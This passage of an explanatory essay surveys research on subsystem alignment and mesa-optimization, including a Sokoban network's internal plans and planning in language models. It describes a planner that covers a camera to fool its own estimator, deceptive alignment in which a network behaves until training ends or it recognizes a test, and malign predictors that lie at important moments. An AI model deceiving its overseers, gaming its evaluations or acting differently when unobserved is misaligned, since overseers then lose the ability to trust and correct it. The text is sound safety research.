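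Kulveit admits he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real "superagent" from a collection of agents that happen to be together. In practice, he uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, asking whether attributing beliefs and goals to the group helps to predict it. The robot and its endgame machine pass, since anyone playing against them would benefit from assuming that the pair wants to win. Unfortunately, the printed table passes for the same reason, although it fails the causal test.

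One reader doubted that the approach was worth the effort. This reader argued that you can model a human mind as several agents, but that the model isn't very useful and has always been more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The reader expected the same of future AI systems, whose components would differ in their abilities without being much like agents. Another reader, drawing on physics, warned that large systems often follow different rules from their parts, so there may be no theory that applies equally at every level.

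A reviewer of Kulveit's post was also not fully convinced by the hierarchy, but thought the underlying question still needed an answer and offered a toy model. In the model, a decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals makes it the uniquely best choice. If two people each toss a coin to choose heads or tails, each toss can show intent, because someone who expects an opponent to exploit a predictable choice does best by being unpredictable. The two tosses together show no intent, because a single agent in control of both choices could pick the outcome it liked most, so no goal would make tossing two coins its uniquely best option. If the two people choose definite sides instead, they can show intent as a pair too. In this model, whether two agents form a third depends on what they do, and can change from one decision to the next.

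### When every member gains

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a theory that meets Kulveit's demand for a single kind of object. An agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the outcomes it favours get high probabilities. To combine agents, multiply their probabilities for each outcome, each raised to the power of that agent's weight, and rescale so that the results add up to 1:

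P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × …, where the weights β add up to 1.

An agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. It gains by joining if its expected utility is higher under the combined distribution than under its own.

Suppose two members of a chess team have to agree on an opening. Both like the Spanish best, and each has a second favourite that the other can't stand.

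| | Spanish | Ann's second choice | Ben's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| Ben | 70% | 0.1% | 29.9% |
| Ann and Ben, equal weights | 95.3% | 2.35% | 2.35% |

Ann's expected utility is −0.62 on her own and −0.53 in the team. Ben gains as much. Each gives up a second choice in return for getting the first almost every time.

With only two outcomes, the members can't all gain. The combined probability always lies between the members' own, and a member gains only if the team gives that member's favoured outcome a higher probability than the member does. If Ann gives the Spanish 60% and Ben gives it 80%, the team ends up near 71%, so Ann gains and Ben loses. Lee and colleagues also prove that averaging the members' probabilities never benefits one member without harming another, however many outcomes there are. With three or more outcomes, all the members of some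 groups can gain under the multiplying rule, but in other groups they can't, whatever their weights.

A company may benefit from a merger while one of its departments loses. Lee and colleagues prove that the same can happen to the components of any agent that joins a group. A designer who has checked that the robot and its machine do well as a team therefore still doesn't know whether the parts inside the robot do well.

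The theory counts almost anything as an agent. A loaded die qualifies, for example, because it gives every outcome some probability. We also can't use the theory to count subagents. Lee and colleagues prove that any such agent can be split into any number of different subagents that combine to give exactly the original. The chess robot would then contain as many subagents as we chose to write down, even before it had built anything.

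Lee and colleagues nevertheless conclude that strengthening a benevolent component of a language model's behaviour can also strengthen an opposing one. Users have found that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out the opposite character with a suitable prompt. If a model's behaviour combines several components, training might give more weight to a benevolent one while keeping the overall behaviour close to what it was. Unless other components that point the same way lose weight, an opposing component then has to gain some. The theorem holds approximately, for small changes, and assumes that the components exist. Lee and colleagues don't claim that these components correspond to identifiable parts of a trained network, so researchers would need another method to find out whether a particular network contains an opposing agent.

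## A search that finds another optimizer

A network could contain an agent that works against the rest of it even if nobody built that agent on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant point out that any intelligent system has to consist of unintelligent parts. An agent facing a hard problem therefore divides the work, and some of its parts may end up pursuing their own goals. They call the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against each other "subsystem alignment", and they trace these conflicts to subgoals, pointers and search.

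### Stairs without a house

An agent that designs houses might assign the stairs to a subagent that optimizes only for stairs. If the subagent is good at this, it may fill the bedrooms with staircases. It should optimize the stairs only as part of the house. But if it had the whole goal of designing a good house, the agent would contain a second house designer and would have saved itself no work.

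The part therefore needs a simpler stand-in that points to the main goal, such as a rating from another part of the system. But a part can often raise its rating by appearing to the rest of the system to do well, even when it isn't.

The planner in Demski and Garrabrant's crude two-part agent could learn to fool the part that forms beliefs. Suppose the belief-forming part puts the chance of success at 0.5. Honest work would raise this estimate to 0.6, while covering a camera to hide failures would raise it to 0.9. A planner that maximizes the estimate would cover the camera. If the belief-forming part could recognize the trick, covering the camera would lead to an estimate below 0.6, and honest work would be the better choice.

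The design works only while the planner isn't much more capable than the part it reports to. Demski and Garrabrant say such a design lacks robustness to relative scale. They give the example of the generative adversarial network, a machine learning method that trains two networks against each other. Typically, one produces fake images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. If either becomes too strong, training can fail because the other no longer learns from the contest.

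Search is harder to control than subgoals or pointers because nobody designs what it finds.

### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

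Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of its parameters. The training process is the base optimizer, and the score it optimizes is the base objective. If the resulting network runs a search of its own, such as through possible chess moves, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the standard it uses to compare options is its mesa-objective. Nobody directly chooses the mesa-objective, even though programmers choose the base objective.

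Hubinger and colleagues note that a mesa-optimizer is the whole trained network, not a subagent inside it. But if the search that finds the mesa-optimizer is part of a larger agent, the mesa-optimizer becomes a subagent of that agent. Suppose the chess robot trains a network to play endgames and then lets it choose the robot's moves. The network is then part of the robot, and it may have a goal that the robot never gave it.

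Training doesn't always favour a network that searches. A few fixed rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. To show why varied tasks are different, Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model. Training has P units of effort to spread over N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. It can also spend f(x) of those units on producing a network that applies x units of its own effort to whatever situation it is in. The total effort per situation is

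(P − f(x))/N + x.

Take P = 1,000 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = 10x².

| Kinds of situation | Best x | Effort per situation | Effort if the network never searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1,000.025 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

In Hubinger and colleagues' model, a network that searches has almost no advantage when there is only one kind of situation, but all the training effort should go into producing such a network when there are a thousand. They admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. They also expect a preference for short programs to favour search, since a general method for solving mazes takes less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. A penalty on running time should have the opposite effect, because ready-made rules give faster answers.

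### A goal that was good enough in training

A mesa-objective has to produce good results during training, or the base optimizer would have selected a different network. It should also be easier to pursue than the base objective, since repeating the same search would save no work. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a search for something that makes pizza may find an optimizer that enjoys kneading dough.

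Two goals can score the same in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training is red. The goal "reach something red" then works as well as "reach a door". The two goals lead to different behavior only when the agent enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

A few counterexamples in training may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that should find cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in one training maze in 1,000. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.001 on average. If training only gets within 0.01 of the best possible score, it may produce this mouse, which will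 fail in almost every maze if the cheese is rarely in the corner after release.

The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how likely it is, because it doesn't model which policies training tends to find. The mouse also needn't be a mesa-optimizer, since a fixed habit of running to the corner would produce the same failure.

A mesa-optimizer that understands its situation has another reason to score well, because training would change its goal if it scored poorly. It may behave as its trainers want until it sees signs that training is over. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, calls this deceptive alignment and notes that mesa-optimizers can arise even when a model is trained only to predict the next word.

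### How long must one watch a program?

Even extensive testing may not expose such a network. Demski and Garrabrant show why with a very simple case in which we want a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. We can't understand the code, so we can only watch the output.

Some programs of length L print 1 for a long time and then print 0. Let BB(L) be the longest time any of them runs before printing 0. To be certain that an unknown program of length L will never print 0, we have to watch it for at least that long. BB(L) is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. If a program could compute even an upper limit on BB(L), we could run any program of length L for that long and learn whether it would ever print 0, which would solve the halting problem. For the simplest kind of Turing machine, the corresponding maximum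 is 107 steps with four internal states and 47,176,870 steps with five.

Restricting the search to fast programs doesn't avoid this, because a slightly longer program can wait much longer. Another idea is to rehearse the release many times during training, so that the network can't distinguish a rehearsal from the real release. But training mostly improves average performance, and a deceptive network may need only one well-timed error.

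Demski and Garrabrant extend the argument to the average program. Even if all the other programs of length L are easy cases, the average wait is about BB(L) divided by the number of programs. The number of programs grows only exponentially with L, so the average wait still grows faster than any computable function.

But an average can be very misleading about a typical program. There are about a million programs of 20 bits. Suppose one of them prints its first 0 after a trillion steps, and every other program that ever prints 0 does so within ten. The average wait is about a million steps, but running each program for ten steps would expose every bad program except one. A program picked at random would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing this short test and printing a 0 later.

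So the argument rules out certainty from testing alone, but not high confidence about randomly chosen programs. Training, however, doesn't choose at random but favours programs that do well in tests, and these could include programs that behave well because they recognize a test. How often training finds such programs is an empirical question that can't be settled with the Busy Beaver function.

### Could pure prediction favour agents?

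AIXI's method of prediction, called Solomonoff induction, has no goals. It only combines the predictions of programs that fit the data, with shorter programs counting for more. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that agents could nevertheless gain control of these predictions. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a fuller version:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings evolve in some of them.
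2. These beings work out that their behaviour affects the output of a short program, and that somebody elsewhere may use such programs to make decisions.
3. They arrange for their program's output to match the data that this person sees, so their program keeps its weight.
4. When an important decision comes up, they produce a false prediction that serves their own goals.

This works only if their program has enough weight compared with honest ones. An honest program that predicts a camera's data has to specify the laws of physics and then locate that camera in the universe, which may take many bits. The beings can work out which cameras matter, so their program doesn't need to include this information. If it saves 20 bits overall, its weight is 2²⁰ (about a million) times greater.

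Xu roughly estimates that a universe with intelligent life might take only 16 bytes to describe. This allows about 6 for the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid of cells that switch on and off, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for reading the output. By comparison, Xu guesses that picking out an important decision based on Solomonoff induction would take about a million bytes. The idea that such a small starting pattern could lead to intelligent life is also a guess.

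One objection is that a program that predicts well and then turns malign must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu replies that the betrayal isn't written into the program, because the beings decide on it themselves. Another objection is that beings in different universes would want different things, so their influence would cancel out. Xu answers that the simplest universe might outweigh the others, or that if a hundred universes had equal influence, each could interfere with a probability of 1%.

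A more basic objection comes from *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could at most simulate people who use a computable approximation. A practical approximation would have to penalize slow programs, and a program that simulates a universe whose inhabitants simulate other universes is extremely slow. If the approximation also runs the beings' own program, they have to simulate themselves, always with a delay, and their simulation may reach each decision too late for them to affect it. A commenter replied that influence doesn't require a full simulation, since one of ten experts advising a government can guess whom it will trust without simulating it. But the beings also have to match a long stream of data, which seems to require much more detailed knowledge than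 the expert needs.

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, takes the argument more seriously than he used to because Solomonoff induction ignores embeddedness. It doesn't assume that the predictor runs on a computer inside the world being predicted. It therefore doesn't favor data from a robot on an inhabited planet over data from the inside of a star, so a non-malign hypothesis needs extra bits to specify the robot. The beings' hypothesis can leave out most of these bits, since the beings would only influence places where somebody makes decisions. Wyeth still guesses that the method isn't malign in practice, because the argument requires many things to be true of the beings and their universe.

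In the discussion under his post, one participant proposed a computable version that considers only programs up to some length and running time. Its total expected error over all predictions has a known limit. Another participant replied that a malign program can stay within that limit and still make its few errors at the moments that matter. Testing has the same weakness, since a good average doesn't show where the errors will fall.

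### Plans inside trained networks

Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that mesa-optimizers would mostly appear in systems more advanced than those of the time. The clearest evidence since then comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without being given a planning procedure. They found plans inside the network and changed its behaviour by altering those plans.

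Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a network of this kind plans in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. In a "right" channel, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it. When two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

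To check that the network uses these plans, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold paths. The share of puzzles it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent take a different action in 86.3% of attempts. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained separately.

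The learned goal differs slightly from the training goal. Every step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so the network should value longer paths less, but its path values don't depend on length. It usually takes the shorter path anyway, because that path connects to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. They conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. That conclusion depends on whether the path values count as an explicitly represented objective, but the network clearly plans. The mismatch is harmless in this case.

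*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends earlier evidence of look-ahead in a chess network to longer plans and alternative moves.

The evidence from language models is more mixed. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Among five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" where it was correct. Suppressing its internal features for the planned word made it do worse. But even the larger models rarely planned far ahead when writing rhyming couplets.

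Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that at the end of the first line, models from three families contained information about the coming rhyme, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, because changing their internal activity changed both the rhyme and the words before it. The studies use different tests, which may explain part of the disagreement. Either way, preparing for a rhyme is very different from having a goal that conflicts with training.

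Researchers have also tested agents for unexpected goals without checking whether the agents run a search internally. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Some agents then went through a second stage of training with a different object. Brown and Young tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, although training had never specified which object in a pair to prefer. The agents' choices were still fairly consistent. After using some of an agent's choices to score each object, they could correctly predict the object it chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that no longer brought any reward.

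These agents had preferences that training hadn't specified, but nobody showed that they searched for ways to satisfy them. The Sokoban network searches, but its goal is nearly the intended one. None of these experiments found a network that searches for ways to achieve a goal seriously different from the intended one.

### Simpler searches and closer inspection

One response is to search only among things too simple to be agents. The house designer could search through possible staircases instead of programs that make staircases. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training many systems on narrow tasks, or penalizing running time so that training produces ready-made rules. They also conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. These restrictions give up some of what makes search useful, since a system that searches can respond to situations nobody prepared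 it for, and an agent with a broad action space will meet many of them.

A designer could instead allow complicated results and inspect them. Reading the code would make the program that prints ones much easier to judge, and Taufeeque and colleagues could read their network's plans directly. But they couldn't explain 21 of its 96 channels, even though the network was small and played only one game. An inspector can also find information that a network doesn't use, as Ma and Rui did with the rhymes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model finding its way around a grid. The model had a rough internal map, and its actions were broadly consistent with it. The paper concludes that testing behaviour isn't enough on its own either, and recommends combining it with internal examination.

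Better training can also make a wrong goal less likely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose training mazes that maximize the mouse's regret, which is how far the mouse falls short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses mazes where the cheese isn't in the corner. Sadek and colleagues prove that a mouse within 0.01 of the best result against a perfect adversary also comes within 0.01 of the best score on any other mix of the same mazes. In their experiments, existing versions of this method still sometimes produced the wrong goal, but less often than ordinary training did.

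The method needs the unusual mazes to be available before release, with correct rewards in them. It also relies on one part of the system to find faults in another. An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee only in proportion to how far it falls short. But a mouse that could recognize training might behave well in every maze the adversary chose.

Demski and Garrabrant advise against any design in which an agent has to outsmart its own parts, unless there is a strong reason to think it always can. Their ideal is a unified system whose parts have no reason to deceive each other. They suggest such a system might solve problems by figuring things out instead of massive search, but they don't know how it could solve an unfamiliar problem without trying things.
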